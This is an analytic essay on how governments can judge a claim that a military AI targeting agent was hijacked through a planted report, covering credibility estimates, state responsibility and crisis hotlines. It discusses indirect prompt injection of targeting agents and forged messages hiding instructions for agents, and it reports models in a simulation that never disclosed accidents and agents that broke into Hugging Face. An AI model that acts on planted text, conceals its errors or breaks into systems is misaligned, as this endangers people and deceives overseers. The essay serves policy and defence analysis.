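Suppose the state that bombed the warehouse tells its neighbour that somebody fed its targeting agent a false report, and that it never meant to kill the neighbour's soldiers. This may be true, but a government that had wanted to kill the soldiers could say the same thing, and so could one whose staff had been careless and wanted to blame an enemy. The neighbour has to decide how much to believe the claim, probably before anyone has found out who wrote the report.

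### What a statement is worth

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if lying is as easy and safe for the speaker as telling the truth. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to show that such statements can still change how states see each other's intentions, and that a war can start because a government kept quiet when speaking would have prevented it. But a statement carries information only if honest governments are more likely to make it than dishonest ones.

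In an illustrative case, the neighbour starts with a 20% probability that somebody manipulated the system, or odds of 1 to 4. The government is 90% likely to claim manipulation if it happened and 60% likely to claim it if it didn't. The claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability to only 27%.

Suppose the government also lets outside inspectors examine its records, and they find nothing that contradicts its story. The neighbour might expect this in 70% of cases where the claim is true and 10% of cases where it is false, because a few liars will have prepared convincing records. The ratio is then 7, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 64%.

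The neighbour can use the same figures to weigh a refusal to provide records. If 90% of honest governments make the claim and 70% both make it and back it with records, then 20% make it without records. Among other governments, 60% make the claim and 10% back it, which leaves 50%. A claim followed by a refusal therefore has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability that the government is honest falls to 9%, lower than it was before the claim.

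The 36% that remains after a successful inspection includes both deliberate attacks and honest mistakes that the government has falsely blamed on manipulation. If mistakes make up half of it, the probability of a deliberate attack is about 18%.

### Costs that a liar would feel more

A government can make its words more believable by attaching a cost to them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to do this. Leaders can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more. Instalment costs, such as accepting foreign observers at a drone base for two years, fall due later whatever happens. A state pays reducible costs now but can recover them by keeping its word. For instance, it could deposit money with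 a neutral bank and get it back once inspectors have the records.

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. That makes the deposit worth considering for a poor country. But Quek studied threats and promises about the future, whereas a hijack claim is about the past. A costly gesture supports such a claim only if it would have cost a lying government more than an honest one.

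| Step | Extra cost to a liar | How a liar could still manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Early admission | It must choose a story before it knows what evidence the victims hold | Prepare the story before the attack |
| Halt to similar systems | It loses a weapon it may have planned to use again | Plan only one strike |
| Compensation | Almost none | Treat the money as part of the price of the attack |
| Outside examiners | They may find the real order, or no sign of the false input | Plant the false input itself |
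| Log hashes lodged abroad before the event | It can't rewrite its records to fit the story | Keep false records from the start |

Compensation helps the victims, but it is the weakest evidence in the table that a system was hijacked. An attacker who deliberately destroyed a radar worth $300 million would gladly pay $20 million to the families of the dead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point about American promises not to use powerful AI against rivals. Such a promise is reassuring only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

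Hashes are easy to produce and reveal nothing about the records they come from, but a foreign government has little reason to trust copies held by another headquarters in the same army. A neutral state or international body should therefore be given a copy before any incident occurs. Examiners will still need to see the records to check them against the hashes, so hashes can strengthen an inspection but can't replace it.

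None of these steps would expose a government that had planted the false input in its own agent.

### Why an honest government might refuse

An army that releases an agent's context record reveals which telephones it can tap, how sharp its satellite images are and what its commanders were worried about at the time. If it admits that the agent was hijacked, it also tells every other adversary that a false post can steer its weapons, perhaps months before anyone has fixed the flaw.

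These are good reasons to refuse, and they make a refusal weaker evidence against the claim. If secrecy meant that only 30% of honest governments opened their records, another 60% would make the claim without backing it, compared with 50% of other governments. After a refusal, the probability that the claim was true would then be 23%, so the refusal would hardly count against it.

The neighbour can learn more from a narrow request than by demanding the whole record. It could ask for a neutral examiner with security clearance to answer a single question, such as whether the post reached the agent before the strike. The rest of the record would stay secret, so a government that refused would find it harder to blame secrecy. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want states to agree in advance which parts of a military system,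 such as its logs, code or training data, they will open to inspection. They acknowledge the objection that inspection can expose weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

Finding an examiner may be difficult too. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of over 100 American security practitioners, which found agreement that their government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. If the United States lacks this capacity, most other countries probably do too.

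Fujimoto and Benz also worry that a government might have no convincing explanation. States usually settle misunderstandings by exchanging evidence, but AI systems can fail in ways that nobody can explain simply or promise to prevent. This is a serious problem when an agent fails spontaneously, but less so when it was manipulated, because a replay test may show exactly which item changed its decision.

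Some governments may say nothing at all, and an AI adviser might not suggest that they speak up. Random accidents escalated a model's action in 18 of the 21 games in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. The simulation prompted the model to consider signalling the accident to its opponent, but no model ever told its opponent that the action was unintended. With no other explanation, the opponents took the accidents as signs of hostile intent. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, on the forum LessWrong, criticises the game because accidents could escalate a crisis but never calm it. That is a fair objection to using the game to estimate how often wars would start, but it doesn't explain why the models didn't disclose the accidents.

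### Drones over Poland, September 2025

Governments already make and hear claims like this about drones, because a state whose drone crosses a border can plausibly blame jamming or spoofing.

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, Poland detected 19 incursions into its airspace, according to EBU's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace* (2025). Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three drones. Russia denied targeting Poland and implied that its drones couldn't fly that far. Polish authorities and several news organisations identified the debris as parts of Russian drones, probably Gerberas, which can carry explosives or serve as decoys.

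The claim of diversion came from Russia's ally Belarus. Its chief of general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said that electronic warfare by both sides had thrown the drones off course, and that Belarus had shot some down and warned Poland and Lithuania about others, according to European Pravda's *Belarus claims that it shot down some drones that veered off course* (2025). President Trump also suggested that the incursion might have been a mistake (DW, 2025), but Poland rejected this.

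Part of Muraveiko's account was true. Brussels Signal's *Poland rebuffs Trump suggestion that Russian drone incursion a possible accident* (2025) reports that Poland's most senior officer, General Wiesław Kukuła, confirmed that the Belarusian warning had arrived and had helped. The warning is decent evidence that Belarus didn't want the drones to surprise Poland, but poor evidence of what Russia wanted, because Belarus could have tracked the drones and sent the same warning whether they were lost or on course. The Russian denial also fits badly with the Belarusian explanation, because jamming couldn't have sent the drones to Poland if they were unable to reach it.

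One powerful jammer could have misdirected a whole group of drones, so nineteen incursions would be too many for an accident only if each drone went astray separately. Polish officials recovered the remains of 17 drones. None was armed, which would fit either a test of Poland's air defences or a group of decoys that had gone off course.

The wreckage might contain better evidence, and Poland had it, so investigators didn't need Russia's permission to examine it. If a drone's memory survived, they could look for the route its operators had programmed. A planned turn into Poland would disprove the claim of diversion, while a target in western Ukraine would support it.

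### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland, 2026

In late March 2026, Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russia's Baltic oil ports came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. One struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Others crashed in Finland that month, and in May one crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported at least four more drones in Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November.

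Ukraine has repeatedly apologised and blamed Russian electronic warfare. Its account contains three separate claims, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

The best-supported claim is that Ukraine didn't mean to hit its allies. Each incident happened during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, and officials saw no sign of deliberate targeting, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Ukraine also depends on these countries for support. If Estonia already thought it 95% likely that a drone had strayed, a bare statement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise this only to about 97%. Ukraine's allies believed its statements mainly because of what they already knew, and Poland would have found the same words from Moscow much less convincing.

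There is also reasonable evidence that Russian interference affected the drones. The Estonian military reported jamming and false satellite signals at the time of the 19 May incident, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). Estonia supports Ukraine, but its report doesn't depend on Ukraine's claims. The report doesn't show that interference pushed this particular drone off course, however. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and a small navigation error can grow over that distance.

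The third claim, that Russia steers the drones into NATO countries on purpose, remains unproven. Ukraine's foreign ministry stated it as fact in May. After a drone damaged a moving car in Lithuania in October, the ministry said only that Russian systems "may have" diverted it (Daily Baltic, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*, 2026). Russia jams signals around its ports to protect them, which could also send drones into Estonia by accident. On 1 September, Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border. One flew towards Narva and turned back, and another crossed the border further south (Myronyshena, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, 2026). These flight paths don't look like precise steering, though one night is too little evidence to judge by.

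Ukraine acknowledged that the drones in Latvia were its own after Latvian officials had avoided confirming their origin for several days, and the affair helped to bring down a friendly government in Riga. Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA on drone incident in Estonia* (2026) reported that Ukraine had offered expert groups to help investigate, and in October it offered Lithuania information about the crash. Flight plans and navigation data would be more convincing than another apology, though Ukraine may prefer to share them privately because the routes would be useful to Russia.

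### Who answers for it in law

The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders, and the Articles make no exception for soldiers whom an enemy has deceived. If an officer approves a strike because of a planted report, it is still an act of the officer's state. An AI agent has no legal personality, so the state can't pass the responsibility to the agent.

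Deception may still affect which rule the state has broken. An officer who honestly mistook the warehouse for a depot did not commit the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. But the state may have breached other duties that don't depend on intent.

If an outsider takes complete control of a drone and flies it into a building, no soldier of the owning state has made the decision, so the act looks more like the outsider's. The state might then be responsible only for failing to secure the drone. Indirect prompt injection falls between such a takeover and the state's own act, because an outsider supplies the command but the agent carries it out with powers that the state gave it. No international court has ruled on such a case, but a court would probably have little sympathy for a state that had let an agent act on whatever it read.

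The state could also plead force majeure, a defence for when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to obey a rule. The defence fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. Negligence doesn't count as force majeure. During the First World War, German and French airmen mistakenly bombed towns in neutral Switzerland, and their governments promised to pay for the damage.

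Russian jamming might have met this test in March 2026, when drones first came down in large numbers. By November, Ukraine could hardly call another stray drone unforeseen. Ukraine says it is exercising its right of self-defence, but that right applies against Russia and doesn't settle who pays for a damaged car in Lithuania. A military that uses language-model agents would have similar trouble calling a hijacking unforeseen, since researchers have been publishing successful injection attacks for years.

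Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A state that bombed a site based on one anonymous post could breach this duty even if the post was a convincing forgery. Whoever planted the post would also be responsible, if the victims could prove who it was, but the attacker would still be responsible for its own breach.

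It is hard to prove a claim when one state holds all the records. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers. It held that a victim who can't reach evidence on another state's territory may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But when Britain withheld some naval orders because they were secret, the court drew no conclusion against it. A court might therefore not penalize a government for withholding its agent's logs.

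The neighbour can therefore demand compensation for the warehouse strike without first deciding whether to believe the hijack claim. It needs to judge the claim mainly to decide whether another attack is likely.

### How people react to AI accidents

The best available study of officials suggests that a government gets less sympathy if a machine was at fault. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. They may have felt the rival was reckless to use the weapon at all, but the published summary doesn't establish their reasons.

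Other people seem to judge machines and humans more equally. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave participants short stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed humans and machines about equally for breaking the same rules. In one of the studies, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other, which gives a leader a reason to draw attention to the software. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) notes that several researchers fear people will blame AI systems instead of their developers, and treats when this would happen as an open question.

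Both findings may be right, because blaming someone and wanting to retaliate against a country are different reactions. A hijack claim could make people less angry at the officer who approved the strike but still leave them wanting to punish the state.

According to *Denying the Obvious* (2024), scholars have also argued that an attacker's refusal to admit an act lets a target that would rather not fight save face, and makes escalation less likely. An experiment described in Political Violence at a Glance's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (2023) casts doubt on this. Respondents read about an explosion that was probably caused by Russia but might have been an accident. They appeared to want the same amount of escalation whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility.

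None of these experiments tested how people respond when a government admits that a weapon was its own but says somebody else took control of it. Researchers could present officials with the same accident and vary the explanation, using, for example, a software fault, a hijack, and a hijack that inspectors had confirmed. Until somebody does this, a government should not assume that saying its weapon was hacked will calm anyone.

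### When "the AI was hacked" becomes a habit

If the excuse works a few times, more governments will use it. In the earlier example, 60% of governments whose systems had not been manipulated claimed that they had been. If that share rises to 90%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and a claim of manipulation leaves the probability at 20%. Governments telling the truth would then be no more believable than if they had said nothing.

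A government that wants to be able to use hijacking as an excuse also has a reason to leave its agent vulnerable, because a hijack claim is harder to believe when the agent is well protected.

One remedy would be to make a state pay for the damage its system causes, even if someone hijacked it. A 1972 treaty already requires states that launch spacecraft to pay for damage on the ground, even when they are not at fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there in 1978. A similar rule for military AI would remove any financial benefit from falsely claiming that a system was hijacked. But an adversary could then hijack a state's weapons to leave it with large bills, so the state would need a right to recover the money from whoever was behind the attack. Governments with many such weapons would probably resist this rule.

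A stricter rule on evidence would help in judging intent. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) suggests that a system for holding states accountable should exclude accusations based on classified evidence that the accused state can't test, though it leaves the details to others. The same rule could fairly apply to excuses. If a government says secret intelligence proves its agent was hijacked, that claim should get no more credit than one made without evidence.

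Repeated claims should be judged differently from a first claim, because after the first hijack the state knows about the weakness. If it puts the same agent back into service without showing an outside examiner what it has changed, its neighbours should treat the next harmful act as the state's own choice. They would still have to allow for an adversary having found a new way in, and comparing the context records from both incidents would show whether the method was the same.

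## Warning the other side and deciding whether to respond

A government may learn that its AI agent has hit the wrong people long before it knows why. It then has to decide whether to tell the victims' government at once or wait until it has an explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the existing rules for such warnings during the Cold War.

### What the Cold War agreements require

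During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. The "hotline" used teleprinters because written messages leave less room for misunderstanding than a telephone call and give people time to think. Each side wrote in its own language. A Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each accidentally cut the cable, so the two countries later added satellite links.

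The hotline was useful in a friendly-fire case in June 1967, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that US carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Soviet and Egyptian radar crews might otherwise have seen the jets as the start of an American attack.

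Under the 1971 agreement on accidents, each country must also notify the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. Article 3 requires the same for unidentified objects on missile-warning systems and "signs of interference with these systems", if they could create a risk of nuclear war. A planted missile track would therefore be a reason to send a warning, even if nobody had fired anything.

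The agreement seems to have made little difference during the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979. The alarm was over in minutes, and Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter within days, after the press had reported it.

Under the 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, ships must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels, and they use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. The two navies report incidents through their attachés and review them once a year. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), Sean Lynn-Jones credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters, partly because naval officers handled complaints privately. The agreement didn't stop incidents that a government wanted. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters the Soviet Union claimed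 off Crimea.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up nuclear risk reduction centres. Staff are on duty day and night, mostly to exchange notices that treaties require. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 under New START alone. In 2013 they agreed to use the centres for questions about serious cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that link to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Because the centres exchange so many routine messages, both sides know that the equipment works and that somebody will read what arrives.

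### The lines that China didn't answer

The United States and China have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008, but calls may go unanswered. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who could discuss the collision.

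China suspended several military talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the US defence secretary. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for one. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023.

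Analysts usually give two reasons for China's silence on crisis lines. Chinese officers need permission from the political leadership before discussing a crisis, so the officer on duty may not be allowed to say anything. Chinese officials have also compared crisis lines to a seat belt for a driver who wants to speed, because they think the lines make Americans feel safer patrolling near China. More reliable equipment would solve neither problem. Giving the duty officer standing permission to acknowledge messages and pass on facts might help with the first.

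### A missile lands in Pakistan, March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, Pakistani air-defence staff saw an object take off from northern India. According to Major General Babar Iftikhar, the Pakistani military's spokesman, it flew towards an Indian test range, then turned and crossed the border. It travelled 124 kilometres into Pakistan at two and a half to three times the speed of sound and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about seven minutes after launch. The object, a cruise missile without a warhead, damaged property but killed nobody.

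India said nothing that night. Iftikhar described the flight at a press conference the next day, and on 11 March India's defence ministry admitted that it had accidentally fired a missile during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable". Bloomberg reported that India had not used the direct line between the two armies' operations chiefs, and that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to fire back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong.

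Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry and asked whether India's armed forces or some "rogue elements" had been in control of the missile. India investigated alone and dismissed three air force officers that August for not following procedure. In a later court case, the air force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in.

India and Pakistan had two agreements that sound relevant, but neither clearly required a warning. A 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was a cruise missile. Because the missile carried no nuclear weapon, it also fell outside a 2007 agreement on nuclear weapons accidents. A rule based on effects, such as "notify us if anything of yours crosses the border", would have required one.

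Pakistan's restraint is encouraging, but the circumstances made it easy. Pakistan's radar had tracked the missile, it had the wreckage, nobody had died, and a ceasefire in Kashmir was holding. In May 2025, when the two countries were fighting, Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them was nuclear. If a launch during those days had been an accident, Pakistan would have had almost no chance of recognising it as one.

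### The missile at Przewodów, November 2022

At about 3.40 pm on 15 November 2022, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from Ukraine, and killed two men. Russia was firing around 90 missiles at Ukraine that day. Poland is a member of NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

The Associated Press reported early on, relying on one anonymous American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. President Volodymyr Zelensky also blamed Russia and called the strike an attack on NATO's collective security. Poland raised the readiness of some of its forces and called in the Russian ambassador. But President Andrzej Duda said that night that he had no conclusive evidence of who had fired the missile, and President Biden said that its path made a launch from Russia unlikely.

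By the next day, Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray. NATO had radar data on the flight, and Polish investigators had the debris. The Associated Press withdrew its story. Zelensky at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, then said he could not be certain. In 2023 the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that Polish investigators had also traced the missile to Ukraine.

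NATO would probably not have attacked Russia that evening even if the first reports had been right. But ministers could easily have made a public accusation, or moved forces, based on one wrong source. The delay did little harm, because no second missile was on its way.

General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, said his staff had tried to connect him with his Russian counterpart and could not. The allies worked out what had happened without Russian help because they could reach the crash site and had their own sensors. They would have been in a much weaker position after a cyberattack whose main evidence was on Russian servers.

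An AI agent summarising reports that night might have counted the news story, Zelensky's statement and dozens of articles quoting both as independent confirmation that Russia had attacked.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out chip exports, the two countries' main quarrel over AI. Within a week the two governments agreed to set up a channel.

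The United States and China have both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the Chinese one. The two texts are almost identical, except that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". Beijing also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A strike caused by a military agent could fall under either arrangement, so the two governments should agree in advance which one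 to use.

It isn't clear what counts as an incident, and experts interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, would include an agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A targeting agent fooled by a planted post doesn't clearly belong to either group.

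A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn the other side. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, the US government could not have warned China during that time, and might sincerely have denied any American involvement. Triolo therefore wants each country to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home first. He also thinks the channel will need some technical staff of its own.

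Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own AI models. But two days before the November meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

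### What the two sides said after Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) adds that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but doesn't report him mentioning weapons. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

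The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had gone further. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first standard would cover an agent that blocks a hostile server, but the second probably wouldn't.

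| Question | What Bessent says the presidents agreed | What the Chinese account contains |
|---|---|---|
| Should people control AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Does this apply to military decisions? | Yes, certainly to major operations | No specific mention |
| What would a person have to do? | Undefined | Undefined |
| Who would check? | Undefined | Undefined |

Later coverage has not filled these gaps. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published at the end of November, notes that no written statement released after the talks includes the military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole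 operation once or would have to confirm every strike. It also notes that Xi and President Biden made a narrower statement in November 2024, about keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Even a strict version would not have prevented the warehouse strike, because an officer approved it. Of the two measures the countries have discussed, the incident channel is more useful in a case like that.

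### An agreement about autonomous incidents

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The idea suits drones and uncrewed ships best. States could agree how close these craft may come to each other's forces and what signal an approaching vessel should give.

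Agents that work on networks or draw up target lists are harder to regulate in this way. Two captains both notice a collision, but a country may not know that an agent has entered its network, and the agent's owner may not know either. An agreement that covered them would need at least three rules:

1. A state sends a warning when one of its systems has caused harm across a border, or may be about to, **whether or not it knows that AI was involved**. Otherwise it would have to finish part of the investigation before it could tell anybody.
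2. It also sends a warning if it finds signs that somebody has tampered with a system that could attack the other side. This extends Article 3 of the 1971 agreement beyond missile warning.
3. Technical staff from both sides meet every year, in private, to go through past incidents and false alarms.

States will like the second rule least because it requires them to admit a weakness that an adversary might still be using. They could start without naming the flaw, by saying only that a system is out of service and that the other side should treat any activity from it as unauthorised.

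The line has to work during a cyberattack or a war. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, runs a project called CATALINK to build a crisis communications system that would keep working when others fail, using a simple device that sends short text messages over several separate routes. In *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the same institute, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. History supports this argument. The risk reduction centres have practised with thousands of routine messages, while the American and Chinese defence link carried very little traffic before the crises in which nobody answered.

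The line must also let the receiver verify who is calling. On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen attacked Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, according to the newspaper Dawn. India denied that its minister had made the call. Dawn reported a year later that the caller was a militant in a Pakistani prison, which would make this a real attempt by a third party to set two nuclear states against each other. Voices are easier to fake now. A dedicated line with coded authentication, and a rule that the receiver always calls back, would have exposed the hoax in minutes.

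### The first message

The first message should contain only what the sender has checked and what the other side needs to avoid a second accident. In this invented example, the state that struck the warehouse sends its first message 45 minutes after the strike.

> Message 1, 03:10 GMT. At 02:25 our aircraft struck a warehouse at the coordinates below. We have since received reports that your soldiers were there and that some are dead. We deeply regret any deaths. Our government did not order an attack on your forces. We do not yet know why the warehouse was on our target list. We have stopped all strikes within 30 kilometres of the site and suspended the system that listed it. Our air defences remain on alert. Two unarmed medical helicopters are ready to help, but they will not approach until you agree. Please tell us how many people need help, and whether any of your aircraft are on their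 way, so that we do not mistake them for hostile ones. The code below is the hash of our records as they stood at 03:00. We will write again at 04:10, even if we have learned nothing new. General Moreau will answer this line until then.

The message doesn't mention hijacking or an enemy, although staff may already suspect both. If it did and they were wrong, the neighbour would have reason to distrust the next message, as Iran did after the first American account of Iran Air 655. The line about the government's orders is the most valuable, so somebody has to check it with every headquarters that could have given such an order. If the check takes until 04:00, the first message should leave that line out.

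The hash commits the sender to its records as they stood within an hour of the strike, before anyone had much time to invent a story and alter the records to fit.

The neighbour can also send the first message if it notices the deaths first. It should describe what it has seen, ask whether the other side fired and whether more fire is coming, and say when it expects an answer. It should also say which forces it is moving and why, since troops spreading out for safety look much the same on radar as troops getting ready to attack.

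People should write and read these messages themselves. A forged incoming message could contain hidden instructions for an agent that reads it. If staff use an agent to translate, the original must stay on the screen beside the translation.

### What anyone can know by when

| Time since the event | Evidence that can exist | Responses that a government can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Minutes** | Readings from a second kind of sensor, a check of the force's own orders, the agent's last actions | Send people to shelter, ready the air defences, disconnect the agent, send a first message |
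| **Hours** | Wreckage, radar tracks, the first wounded and witnesses, a saved context record, the other side's reply | Close airspace, call in the ambassador, consult allies, move forces back from the border |
| **Days** | Replay tests, publication times of suspect posts, an admission by the other side | Suspend flights or trade, recall an ambassador, demand that an examiner see the records |
| **Weeks** | Reports from outside examiners, log-in records from platforms, proof that somebody forged a clue | Impose sanctions with an end date, claim compensation, bring a court case |

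These times come from cases that went fairly well. The allies took less than a day to assess the explosion at Przewodów, India admitted its accidental missile launch after two days, and Kaspersky took 27 days to publish its proof that somebody had forged the evidence in Olympic Destroyer. Identifying the culprit may take years, so a government that insists on doing so before it acts may never respond.

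A response that kills people can't be undone. A public accusation is also hard to withdraw, because the public remembers it and ministers don't like to look weak. A retaliatory cyberattack can spread further than the attackers planned, even though it may seem mild.

A government can estimate roughly whether it should wait before retaliating. In an illustrative case, it thinks there is a 60% chance that its neighbour attacked deliberately, and striking an innocent neighbour would do 100 units of harm. If the government retaliates now, the expected harm from that mistake is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If it waits a day, new evidence will clear an innocent neighbour in 80% of cases and will always confirm a guilty one, so the expected harm falls to 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8. But if the attack was deliberate, waiting does some harm of its own, D. Waiting is better if 0.6 × D + 8 is less than 40, which means that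 D must be below about 53, or just over half the harm of striking an innocent neighbour.

Waiting is sometimes dangerous, because an attacker may have more missiles ready and may use the delay to destroy the forces that would have stopped it. But defenders can shoot down an incoming missile or move people out of its way without knowing why it was launched. The decision about whether to wait applies to retaliation, which usually loses little of its effect if delayed by a day.

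### Stalling, lying and fishing for secrets

An attacker could use a channel to gain time. In December 1941, Japanese diplomats were still talking to the US government while their navy's carriers sailed towards Hawaii, and they delivered Japan's final note after the bombing had begun. A government can limit this risk by never pausing its defences in exchange for talks. Each message should also include a time for the next one. If that message doesn't come, or the other side keeps moving forces it said it had stopped, that is evidence that it is using the channel to gain time.

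States have also lied through private channels. In 1962 a Soviet official, Georgi Bolshakov, privately assured the Kennedy family that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba. He may have believed this, but American reconnaissance aircraft then photographed the missile sites. A state that receives a message through an incident channel should weigh it as it would weigh a claim that a system was hijacked. The most useful messages are those the receiver can check for itself, such as "we have stopped all strikes within 30 kilometres". If the sender is lying and the strikes continue, the receiver's radar can detect them.

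The worry about secrets is the hardest to answer. A state could send a false warning to see how quickly the other side replies and what it knows. It could also cause a small incident to find out whether its planted text had reached an agent. If staff replied, "We have suspended the system that listed it", whoever wrote the warehouse post would learn that the post had worked. Staff who suspect manipulation may prefer to say, "We have stopped strikes in the area", which protects the neighbour equally well. Triolo thinks the US–China channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

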